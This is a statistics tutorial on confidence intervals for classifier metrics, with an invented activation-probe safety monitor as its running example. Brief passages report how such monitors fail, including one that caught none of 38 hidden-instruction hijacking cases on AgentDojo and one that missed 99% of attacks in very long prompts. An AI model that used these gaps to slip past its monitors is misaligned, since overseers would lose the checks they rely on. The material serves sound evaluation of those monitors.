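# Error bars for classifier metrics: Wilson intervals, bootstrap intervals and cross-validation spread

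## What an error bar on a classifier result measures

An error bar is a line or range around a measured score that shows how much the score might have differed if some part of the measurement had changed. A classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes, is often scored by a percentage, such as the share of dangerous requests it caught in a test set with known answers. That percentage would have been somewhat different with other test requests, other training data, or the same training data and another random starting point. Statisticians have methods for each of these kinds of variation, but the resulting bars all look the same on a chart.

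Many classifier metrics are reported without error bars. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, searched informally for psychology articles that used language models and reported such metrics, and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. When a paper does give one, the reader still has to find out what the authors let vary and what they held fixed.

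### Probes, monitors and an invented test

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in the text. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement at Google DeepMind, in which the probe reads activations from one middle layer and reduces them to a single score. A score above a threshold can trigger a countermeasure against misuse. The probe adds very little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. A probe used as an alarm in this way is called a monitor.

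For concreteness, take an invented case, which will serve throughout. A team has trained a probe to detect harmful conversations and has frozen both its weights and its alarm threshold. It then runs the probe on 1,100 new conversations with known labels, 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless. The probe flags 90 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. A table that sorts the examples by true class and by the classifier's verdict is a confusion matrix:

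| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 10 false positives (FP) | 990 true negatives (TN) | 1,000 |

Most of the usual metrics are ratios of these counts.

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful conversations that the probe flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 90/100 = 0.90.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless conversations that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 10/1,000 = 0.01.
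- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 90/100 = 0.90.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is also 0.90.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 1,080/1,100, or about 0.98. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe that never flagged anything would reach 0.91 on the same conversations.

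Precision and F1 depend on how many harmful and harmless conversations the team happened to collect, while recall and FPR don't, because each concerns only one class. In the invented test one conversation in eleven is harmful, but in real traffic the figure might be one in a thousand. Among a million conversations with that mix, the probe would flag about 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 90% to about 8% with no change in the probe. An error bar around the 0.90 wouldn't reflect this drop, because it assumes that every repetition of the test would keep the one-in-eleven mix. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests its probes on sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and sensibly reports metrics that don't depend on the mix.

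One of those metrics is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves. It has a simpler reading as a probability. If S⁺ is the score of a random harmful conversation and S⁻ that of a random harmless one, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 1 means that every harmful conversation scores higher than every harmless one. The invented probe has an AUROC of 0.95, so the harmful conversation has the higher score in 95,000 of the 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs, counting each tie as half.

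The confusion matrix does not determine the AUROC. The 90 flagged harmful conversations all score higher than the 990 unflagged harmless ones, so the probe ranks those 89,100 pairs correctly. The 10 flagged harmless conversations all score higher than the 10 missed harmful ones, so it ranks those 100 pairs incorrectly. The remaining pairs could be ranked correctly or incorrectly, so the same four counts are compatible with any AUROC from 0.891 to 0.999.

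An error bar around AUROC is no substitute for one around recall, because AUROC averages over all pairs of positive and negative cases, including many with scores far from the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses hidden instructions to try to hijack an agent that uses tools. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

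### Standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

Authors use all three of these after a "±" sign, and they can differ severalfold in length.

Suppose the team trains its probe ten times and changes only the random seed, the number that determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The ten recalls average 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.02, which means that a single run typically lands about 0.02 from the average. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary if the team repeated the whole set of ten runs. For n independent values, it is the standard deviation divided by √n, here 0.02/√10, or about 0.006. With ten runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends 2.26 standard errors to each side, a multiple taken from the t distribution, so the interval is 0.90 ± 0.014.

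So one experiment yields bars of 0.020, 0.006 and 0.014. With a thousand runs, the last two would shrink almost to zero, while the standard deviation would stay roughly the same, because extra runs do not make individual runs less variable. Readers need the standard deviation to judge how badly the next training run could turn out, and the standard error to compare averages.

The same arithmetic works within a single test. If each of the 100 harmful conversations is scored 1 when the probe flags it and 0 when it doesn't, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and their mean (the recall) has a standard error of about 0.3/√100 = 0.03. This 0.03 measures how much the result would vary with a different sample of conversations, while the 0.006 measures how much it would vary with a different set of seeds, and neither includes the other source of variation.

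### What the 95% refers to

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that is meant to produce ranges containing the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The share that actually contain it is the procedure's coverage, which can be checked by simulation. In a tutorial on confidence intervals for machine-learning classifiers, Raschka generated artificial datasets with 1,000 training examples, 1,000 test examples and another ten million examples for computing each model's true accuracy. He repeated this 1,000 times. Of the 95% intervals he tested, the textbook normal-approximation interval contained the true accuracy in 95.6% of the repetitions, and an interval from resampling the test set did so in 94.5%. Another, based on the .632 bootstrap, which retrains the model and blends training accuracy with held-out accuracy, did so in only 83.2%.

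A 95% confidence level means that the procedure produces intervals containing the true value in 95% of samples. It doesn't mean that one computed interval, say 0.80 to 0.95, has a 95% probability of containing the true recall. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) shows why with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating the mean of a continuous quantity. The procedure takes two independent observations and reports the whole number line if the first is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. The reported interval contains the true mean in exactly half of all samples, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But nobody who has seen the result would give it a 50% chance of being right, since the whole line certainly contains the mean and the empty interval certainly doesn't.

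The same logic applies to sensible intervals. The frozen probe has a fixed true recall on conversations of this kind, and a range computed from one test either contains it or does not. Giving that range a probability of containing the true recall requires a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible recalls before the test. The result is then a Bayesian credible interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found misreadings in every population studied, including highly educated people with long experience.

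Researchers disagree about how serious the mistake is. Miller and Ulrich, who criticized an earlier survey that counted the probability reading as an error, attributed much of the confusion to the several meanings of "probability". In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, their opponents agree about the wording but maintain that the reading doesn't follow from any common definition of probability. For a recall measured on 100 conversations, the practical effect looks small to moderate, because a Bayesian interval with a flat prior is almost the same as a good frequentist one.

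Two other misreadings probably do more harm to results about monitors. One is to treat the interval as a forecast of the next test. *On variation and uncertainty* cites work by Cumming and colleagues in which the mean of a replication fell inside the original study's 95% interval only about 83% of the time. This happens because the second result has its own sampling error, which the first interval doesn't account for.

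The other mistake is to forget that the 95% depends on assumptions. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) emphasises that the stated coverage holds for intervals computed from valid models, and that a valid model includes assumptions about how people collected the data and which analyses they chose to present. If the team's 100 harmful conversations are really 20 scenarios in five paraphrases each, or if the team tried thirty probes and reported the best, the formula still returns a range, but that range no longer has 95% coverage.

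### This probe, or probes trained this way

An interval estimates a specific quantity, called the estimand. Two estimands are easy to confuse because both are called things like "the probe's performance".

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, write them in terms of prediction error. Let (X, Y) be the training data, and let Err_XY be the expected error, on a new example from the same population, of the one model fitted to those data. Averaging over all the training sets of the same size that one might have drawn gives

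$$\text{Err} = \mathbb{E}[\text{Err}_{XY}].$$

The first quantity describes a particular trained model, and the second describes a training procedure. The same distinction applies to recall, FPR and AUROC. An operator about to switch on a particular monitor needs the first, while a researcher who wants to know whether attention probes beat linear probes in general needs the second.

A team can have a large amount of data about one probe's recall and still know almost nothing about how recall varies across retraining, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that retraining on fresh data produces probes whose true recalls range from 0.80 to 0.95. If the team tests its frozen probe on a million harmful conversations, it will know that probe's recall almost exactly but learn little about the range. If it instead trains a thousand probes on a thousand fresh datasets, it will know the average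 recall very well, but the frozen probe's recall could still be anywhere between 0.80 and 0.95.

Published probe results include both estimands and some that fit neither description. Tyagi and Heimersheim ask whether a few positive examples are enough to train a reliable probe, which is a question about a procedure, and they train over ten random seeds. The seed also shuffles the dataset splits, so the spread mixes the choice of training examples with everything else that the split and the seed control. That is reasonable for their question, but it isn't seed spread in the narrow sense, which is measured with the data held fixed.

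Kramár and colleagues train each probe design with 100 seeds and keep the seed that does best on validation data. The 95% interval for the chosen probe estimates how its test error would vary if they repeated the training and selection with another 100 seeds. The same chart includes a prompted language model that classifies the requests. It runs once, with no randomness, and its 95% interval reflects the finite size of the test set. They explain the difference in the appendix, but a reader who looks only at the chart would compare the two intervals as if they measured the same thing.

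*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports error bars for training uncertainty but not for test-sampling uncertainty. The intervals for its probes come from three training runs. For prompted language models, the paper states that "error bars do not make sense" because the method is fully deterministic. This is right about training uncertainty, but a deterministic classifier would still get a different score on a different sample of test conversations. One of the paper's test sets has 86 conversations, half of them high-stakes, so a single conversation among the 43 positives moves recall by more than two percentage points.

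### Sources of variation

At least seven things could have gone differently in a result like the invented one.

The test and training samples are both finite draws from larger populations. The random seed changes the fitted probe even when the data stay the same. If the monitored model generates its replies at random, its activations, and sometimes the correct label, change from one attempt to the next, so Gao ran ten attempts per case. The threshold is usually an estimate too. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Labels can also be wrong, whether they come from people or from another language model, as in McKenzie and colleagues' evaluation sets.

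Finally, the conversations in deployment may differ in kind from those in the test set, and the error rate can then be much higher. In a study by Kramár and colleagues, a simple linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in very long ones.

Four common error bars differ in which of these sources they cover. The Wilson interval comes from a formula for proportions such as recall. The test-set bootstrap recomputes a metric on many samples drawn with replacement from the test examples. Fold spread is the standard deviation of a metric over the folds of a cross-validation. Cross-validation splits the data into, say, ten parts and tests on each part in turn, using a model trained on the other nine. Seed spread is the standard deviation over training runs that differ only in their seed. The table shows what each error bar allows to vary in its ordinary form.

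| Source | Wilson interval | Test-set bootstrap | Fold spread | Seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sample | yes | yes | yes, in small portions | no |
| Training sample | no | no | partly: training sets overlap | no |
| Random seed | no | no | only if it changes between folds | yes |
| Sampling of the monitored model's replies | as part of the test sample | as part of the test sample | as part of the data | no |
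| Alarm threshold | no | only if each resample includes a new estimate | only if each fold has its own | only if each run has its own |
| Wrong labels | no | no | no | no |
| Shift between test and deployment | no | no | no | no |

The entries for the model's replies assume one fresh reply per conversation. The variation between replies is then already included in the variation between conversations and needs no separate treatment. With ten replies to each prompt, replies to the same prompt are correlated, and the simple formulas no longer apply.

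Two columns of the table have a "yes" in the first row and almost nothing below it. How serious that gap is depends on how much variance the other sources produce. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several of these sources on five tasks in image analysis, language and peptide binding. They varied one source at a time, with 200 repetitions for each source in the training procedure. Resampling the data produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. On the classification tasks, a simple binomial model of a finite test set predicted close to the variation that resampling produced, so the size of the test set seems to account for most of that variation.

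This ranking may not hold for probes. Kramár and colleagues report the opposite order with their test sets, where picking the best of 100 seeds typically contributed more uncertainty than test sampling did. The two findings are compatible because test-sampling variance is inversely proportional to the number of test examples, while seed variance does not shrink as the test set grows. Which one is larger therefore depends on the size of the test set. The separate variances can't simply be added up because, as Bouthillier and colleagues point out, the sources are not independent.

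### What the team can learn from its one test

The invented test has one frozen probe, one frozen threshold and one set of conversations. If the conversations are independent and correctly labelled, the team can estimate three things: the share of further harmful conversations of the same kind that this probe would flag at this threshold, the share of harmless ones it would flag, and the AUROC, which measures how well the probe's scores rank harmful conversations above harmless ones. The first estimate is based on 100 conversations and the second on 1,000. The relevant uncertainty for all three is test-sampling uncertainty, which the team can calculate without retraining anything. To estimate precision in real traffic, the team also needs to know the share of real conversations that are harmful, which the test doesn't measure.

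The team would need other data to answer other questions. It would have to retrain the probe, ideally on new examples, to find out whether next month's retrained version will also reach 0.90. It would have to repeat its method of setting thresholds on new calibration data to find out how reliably that method yields a 1% FPR, since the test measures only how the existing threshold performs. If users start to paste in whole code repositories or write in a language the test doesn't include, the team will need labeled conversations of that kind.

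## Wilson intervals for recall, false-positive rate and other proportions

Recall is one count divided by another, which makes its test-sampling uncertainty fairly easy to work out. Let p be the frozen probe's true recall, the share it would flag among all harmful conversations of the kind in the test. If the n = 100 harmful test conversations are independent draws, the number flagged follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The observed recall, written p̂, then varies from test to test with a standard error of

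$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The trouble is that this formula contains p, which the team doesn't know. The Wald and Wilson intervals handle that problem differently.

### From the score test to the interval

The Wald interval puts the observed value in place of the unknown one:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Here z is the number of standard errors on either side of the mean needed to cover the desired share of a normal distribution, which is 1.96 for 95%. For 90 out of 100, the interval is 0.90 ± 1.96 × 0.03, or [0.841, 0.959].

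Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, kept the unknown p in the formula and solved for it. Take any candidate value of p and suppose for a moment that it is the true recall. The score test measures how far p̂ lies from that candidate, in standard errors computed from the candidate itself, and rejects the candidate if the distance is more than z. The Wilson interval is the set of candidates that survive:

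$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides, multiplying by n and collecting the powers of p gives

$$(n+z^2)\,p^2 - (2n\hat p + z^2)\,p + n\hat p^2 \le 0.$$

The left side is a parabola that opens upwards, so the inequality holds between its two roots. The quadratic formula gives them as

$$p = \frac{2n\hat p + z^2 \pm z\sqrt{z^2 + 4n\hat p(1-\hat p)}}{2\,(n+z^2)}.$$

With n = 100, p̂ = 0.90 and z² = 3.84, the inequality is 103.84p² − 183.84p + 81 ≤ 0, and its roots are 0.826 and 0.945. For the false-positive rate of 10 out of 1,000, the same inequality gives an interval of 0.54% to 1.83%.

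The Wilson interval for an observed recall of 0.90 extends 0.074 below it but only 0.045 above it, because the standard error depends on the probe's true recall. The standard error is 0.038 at the lower limit, a true recall of 0.826, and 0.023 at the upper limit, 0.945. Each limit is 1.96 of its own standard errors from 0.90. The Wald interval uses a standard error of 0.03 in both directions, so it is wrong at both ends. It excludes a true recall of 0.83, although 0.90 is only 1.9 standard errors from that value, and it includes 0.955, although 0.90 is more than 2.6 standard errors away.

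The midpoint of the Wilson interval is also no longer p̂. It is

$$\frac{n}{n+z^2}\,\hat p + \frac{z^2}{n+z^2}\cdot\frac12,$$

a weighted average of the observed proportion and one half. At 95% confidence this is the proportion the team would get after adding about two successes and two failures to the data. With 100 conversations, p̂ has 96% of the weight and the midpoint is 0.885. With 20 conversations it would have only 84%. The pull towards one half doesn't mean that the team should report a recall of 0.885. The best single figure is still 0.90, drawn with a longer bar below it than above.

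### No false alarms, or no misses

If the probe had flagged none of the 1,000 harmless conversations, p̂(1 − p̂) would be zero and the Wald interval would run from 0% to 0%. Similarly, if the probe caught all 30 of 30 harmful conversations, the Wald interval for recall would be 1.00 ± 0.00, even though 30 conversations are too few to show that a probe never misses.

The Wilson interval has a simple form when the observed proportion is 0 or 1. With no events in n trials, it runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), and with n events in n trials, it runs from n/(n + z²) to 1. If a probe raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless conversations, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is 0.38%. If it catches all 30 harmful conversations in a test, the lower limit on its recall is 0.886. A probe that misses one harmful conversation in ten would still catch all 30 in about 4% of such tests.

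The formula is just as useful for bad results. Gao's AgentDojo monitor, described above, caught none of 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. If those cases can be treated as independent, the upper limit for its recall at that threshold is 9.2%, so an unlucky choice of cases is not a plausible explanation for the poor result.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

The Wald interval is unreliable even when its bars don't have zero width. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the coverage of the 95% Wald interval directly from the binomial distribution and found it both too low and erratic. With n = 100, the coverage is 95.2% when the true proportion is 0.106 and 91.1% when it is 0.107. By symmetry, the same figures apply to recalls of 0.894 and 0.893, which are almost exactly the recall the invented probe seems to have.

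More data do not reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. For a true proportion of 0.5%, a realistic false-positive rate, Brown and colleagues found coverage of 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one false alarm, which make up about 15% of all samples. Their upper Wald limit is about 2.958/n, which is just above 0.5% when n is 591 and just below it when n is 592, so at 592 the interval no longer contains the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials, then falls to 85.2% at 954.

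Textbooks usually say to use the Wald interval only under a condition, such as np(1 − p) being at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues collected such rules from eleven popular texts and found them all inadequate. With n = 40 and p = 0.5, for example, np(1 − p) is 10, but coverage is only 91.9%.

Coverage fluctuates for any fixed rule applied to whole-number counts, but the Wilson interval's coverage fluctuates much less than the Wald interval's. In large samples with at least five expected events and five expected non-events, Wilson coverage can fall to 93.6%, against 87.0% for Wald. Wilson does worst when the true proportion is very close to 0 or 1. If a monitor's true false-positive rate is so low that the expected number of false alarms in the test is 0.18, coverage drops to about 84%. In 84% of such tests there are no false alarms, and the interval contains the true rate. In the rest,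 even a single false alarm puts the lower limit just above the true rate. Brown and colleagues correct this by replacing the lower limit after one, two or three events with a value from the Poisson distribution. For one false alarm in 1,000, the correction reduces the lower limit from 0.018% to 0.005%. An operator who mainly cares about the upper limit can ignore it.

Anglin ran simulations for the high scores and small samples typical of text classifiers. She set the true proportion to 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95, drew independent samples of 10 to 250 examples, and counted how often each 95% interval contained the true value. At a true proportion of 0.95, Wald coverage was 66% with 20 examples and 40% with 10. Coverage with 10 examples was so low almost entirely because a classifier with a true recall of 0.95 catches all 10 in 60% of samples, and the Wald interval then has zero width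 at 1.00.

In the same simulations, Wilson coverage was mostly within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, with a low of 89% at n = 11 and a true proportion of 0.95. Coverage can be lower with smaller samples. With three attempts and a true success rate of 0.95, the interval contains 0.95 only if all three succeed, which happens 86% of the time (two successes give an upper limit of 0.939). *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) sensibly uses Wilson intervals for the success rates of software agents, but it overstates their coverage by describing it as near-nominal even with three attempts and success rates near 0 or 1.

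### The case against normal approximations in small evaluations

Wald intervals are standard in evaluations of language models. Authors usually justify them by the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent values are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using these intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. They point out that such tests are increasingly common because expert-written questions are expensive. They show that some Wald intervals have zero width and others extend past 100% on real results, including those from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

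Their main evidence is a simulation in which they drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and repeated the simulation with five random seeds. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior contained it at close to the stated rate even with very few questions.

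The Bayesian result is less impressive than it looks, because a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior has the right average coverage by construction when the true accuracies come from a uniform distribution. Bowyer and colleagues also tested priors that didn't match the true distribution, and report that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation and often did better. This weaker claim is enough for their argument. The average of 92.5% also overstates how well Wald intervals work for monitors, since it includes many accuracies in the middle of the range, and good monitors have recalls near 1 and false-positive rates near 0.

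They concede that the normal approximation is usually adequate when its assumptions hold, but deliberately avoid naming a sample size at which it becomes safe. Any such number would be misleading for false-positive rates. If the true rate is 0.5%, a team that tests a thousand harmless conversations should expect only five false alarms, and the 592-trial example shows what can happen when the expected count is that low. The expected number of events is a better guide than n. Since the Wilson interval takes no extra work to compute, there is little reason to look for the point where Wald becomes acceptable.

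### Agresti–Coull, Clopper–Pearson and Beta-posterior intervals

Three other intervals avoid the worst of Wald's problems.

The Agresti–Coull interval adds z²/2 successes and z²/2 failures to the data (about two of each at 95%) and applies the Wald formula to the result. It has the same midpoint as the Wilson interval and is never shorter. It can extend below 0 or above 1, in which case the limit is set to 0 or 1.

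The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the value of p at which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is 2.5%. Its upper limit is the value at which the probability of a count no higher than the observed one is 2.5%. With no false alarms in 1,000, the upper limit solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives 0.37%. Coverage is never below 95% but is often well above it, so the interval tends to be longer than necessary.

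The Beta-posterior interval is a Bayesian credible interval. Its usual prior, which Bowyer and colleagues also chose, is uniform, meaning that every recall from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the test. After x successes in n trials, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

The table shows all five 95% intervals for the invented test and for the two perfect scores.

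| Method | Recall, 90 of 100 | FPR, 10 of 1,000 | FPR, 0 of 1,000 | Recall, 30 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.841–0.959 | 0.38%–1.62% | 0%–0% | 1–1 |
| Wilson | 0.826–0.945 | 0.54%–1.83% | 0%–0.38% | 0.886–1 |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.824–0.947 | 0.52%–1.86% | 0%–0.46% | 0.865–1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.824–0.951 | 0.48%–1.83% | 0%–0.37% | 0.884–1 |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.825–0.944 | 0.55%–1.83% | 0.003%–0.37% | 0.888–0.999 |

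Apart from Wald, the methods give nearly the same intervals on the invented test. They differ a little more when the observed proportion is near 0 or 1. The Beta-posterior interval cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end, so it excludes a recall of exactly 1 even after a perfect score. Brown and colleagues favour another prior, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. For 30 out of 30 it gives a lower limit of 0.920, noticeably higher than the others. Brown and colleagues consider this limit too high and propose replacing it with the Clopper–Pearson value, 0.884.

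Experts disagree mildly about which interval to use. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for n up to 40, and Agresti–Coull above that because it is the easiest to present. They call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless guaranteed coverage is required. Anglin prefers Agresti–Coull throughout because its coverage never fell below 92.5% in her simulations, but she considers Wilson and Clopper–Pearson reasonable too. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Beta posterior.

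Agresti–Coull is simple to compute, which mattered more when people computed intervals by hand. A later theoretical paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002), found that Agresti–Coull intervals have the greatest expected length of the methods it compared, and the table shows the effect at zero false alarms. Wilson therefore seems the best default for ordinary reporting of recall and false-positive rates. Clopper–Pearson is better when someone will rely on the limit as a guarantee, for example in a written claim that a monitor's false-positive rate is below some maximum. The Beta posterior suits a team that has real prior information or wants to feed the uncertainty into a further calculation by drawing random values of p.

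A claim that a rate is below some maximum needs only an upper limit, so the whole 5% error can go on that side. With no events in n trials, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit is close to 3/n (the rule of three). For 1,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm, the one-sided limit is 0.30%, compared with 0.37% for the upper end of the two-sided interval. The author should state whether the reported limit is one-sided or two-sided.

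### Which count is n

In all these formulas, n depends on the metric and is rarely the size of the whole test set. It is the number of harmful conversations for recall, the number of harmless ones for FPR, the number the probe flagged for precision, and all 1,100 for accuracy.

| Metric | Successes | n | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90 true positives | 100 harmful | 0.900 | 0.826–0.945 |
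| FPR | 10 false positives | 1,000 harmless | 1.0% | 0.54%–1.83% |
| Precision | 90 true positives | 100 flagged | 0.900 | 0.826–0.945 |
| Accuracy | 1,080 correct verdicts | 1,100 in total | 0.982 | 0.972–0.988 |

A team that used the size of the whole test set, n = 1,100, for recall would get a bar of about ±0.018 instead of ±0.06. This mistake is easy to make when positives are a small part of a large test set. For every row, the conversations must also be independent and the threshold must be frozen. Related conversations carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If the team had chosen the threshold so that exactly 10 of these 1,000 harmless conversations exceeded it, that choice would have fixed the count at 10, so the count would not be binomial.

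Precision needs more care than the other metrics, because both its value and its n depend on the mix of the test set. If the team had collected 10,000 harmless conversations instead of 1,000, and the probe had again flagged 1% of them, precision would be 90/190, or 0.47. The Wilson interval would be 0.40 to 0.54, which doesn't overlap with the 0.826 to 0.945 in the table. (When the team fixes the numbers of harmful and harmless conversations in advance, the binomial model for precision and accuracy is also only approximate. In this example it makes the intervals slightly too wide.)

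To estimate precision in deployment, it is better to start from recall r, false-positive rate f and the share π of real conversations that are harmful:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If one conversation in a thousand is harmful and recall is held at 0.90, the Wilson limits for FPR correspond to precisions of about 14% and 5%. The previous section's estimate of 8% is therefore quite uncertain, almost entirely because it is based on only ten false alarms.

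### Why F1 and AUROC need other methods

A binomial proportion is the share of successes among n independent trials, each of which either succeeds or fails. F1 doesn't have this form. In terms of counts it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

which for the invented test is 180/200. It looks like a proportion, but there were never 200 trials, since each true positive counts twice. Putting n = 200 into the Wilson formula would treat 90 detected conversations as 180.

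There are two analytic alternatives, both of which Bowyer and colleagues work out. One is the delta method, which approximates F1 by a straight line near the observed value and so obtains a standard error:

$$\text{SE}(F_1) \approx \sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)(2-F_1)}{2\,TP+FP+FN}}.$$

The standard error here is 0.022, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.856 to 0.944. But this is also a normal approximation, so the interval again has zero width at a perfect score. A Bayesian alternative treats the four cells of the confusion matrix as categories with unknown probabilities, gives them a uniform prior, draws a few thousand sets of probabilities from the posterior and computes F1 for each. In simulations, the coverage of the resulting intervals was close to the stated confidence level. The bootstrap is more common and works for both F1 and AUROC, but it has problems of its own with small samples.

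AUROC is a proportion of pairs, but a Wilson interval that counts each pair as an independent observation is too narrow. The invented probe ranks 95,000 of 100,000 pairs correctly, so a Wilson interval with n = 100,000 would be about 0.95 ± 0.001. However, the test contains only 100 harmful conversations, and each appears in 1,000 pairs, so a single harmful conversation with an unusually low score can cause as many as 1,000 pairs to be ranked incorrectly.

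### How many examples a test needs

The same formulas can be run backwards before the team collects any data. If the team expects a proportion p and wants a 95% interval of about ±h, a first approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}.$$

For p = 0.90 and h = 0.05 this gives 138. Anglin calculated more accurate values from the Agresti–Coull interval, and they are slightly higher at high proportions:

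| Expected proportion | ±0.10 | ±0.075 | ±0.05 | ±0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 78 | 140 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 0.80 | 61 | 108 | 245 | 983 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 69 | 145 | 562 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 48 | 93 | 314 |

These sample sizes count only the cases in the metric's denominator, so for recall they are numbers of harmful conversations. If the team samples at random from a source in which one conversation in eleven is harmful, it needs about 1,600 conversations to get 145 harmful ones. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many. It is also risky to choose the sample size based on the recall one hopes for. A team that expects 0.95 and collects 93 harmful conversations will get a wider interval than planned if recall turns out to be 0.80.

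A half-width of 0.05 is too wide to be useful for false-positive rates, since the rate itself may be only 0.01. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,600 harmless conversations. Often the team wants to show that the rate is below a given value, and the zero-event formula then gives the smallest test that could succeed. To get the upper Wilson limit under 0.1%, the team needs at least 3,838 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

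The same calculation applies to claims of high recall. If a monitor catches every harmful conversation in the test set, the lower Wilson limit reaches 0.90 with 35 conversations, 0.95 with 73, and 0.99 with 381. If it misses one, a lower limit of 0.95 requires 110 conversations instead of 73. A team that tests only the minimum number will therefore fall short of its target if the monitor makes a single mistake. A monitor with a true recall of 0.98 would miss at least one of 73 conversations about three times out of four.

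## Bootstrap intervals from a single test set

F1 and AUROC aren't binomial proportions, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply to them directly. The bootstrap uses simulation instead. It draws thousands of samples with replacement from the test set, each the same size as the original, computes the metric on each, and uses the spread of the results to estimate test-sampling uncertainty.

1. Run the frozen probe once on all 1,100 conversations and store each score with its label.
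2. Draw 100 harmful conversations at random from the 100 in the test, with replacement, and 1,000 harmless ones from the 1,000 in the same way.
3. Compute recall, F1, AUROC or any other metric on this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 values of the metric.
5. Sort the values and take the 250th and the 9,750th as the ends of a 95% interval.

Only the first step uses the language model or the probe, so the rest usually takes seconds. Because the draws are with replacement, a resample might contain one conversation three times and another not at all. Any given harmful conversation is missing from about 37% of the resamples.

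Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains why this works. The team can't collect thousands of new test sets from the population to see how much recall varies among them, so it uses the conversations it has in place of the population and draws the new test sets from those. The standard deviation of the 10,000 values then estimates the metric's standard error.

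Resampling does not improve the recall estimate. If the team happened to draw an easy set of conversations and the true recall is 0.85, the resampled recalls will still centre on the observed 0.90.

### What more resamples can fix

A bootstrap interval has two sources of random error. The test set is a finite sample from the population, and the 10,000 resamples are a finite sample of all possible resamples of the test set. Drawing more resamples reduces only the error from the second source, called Monte Carlo error.

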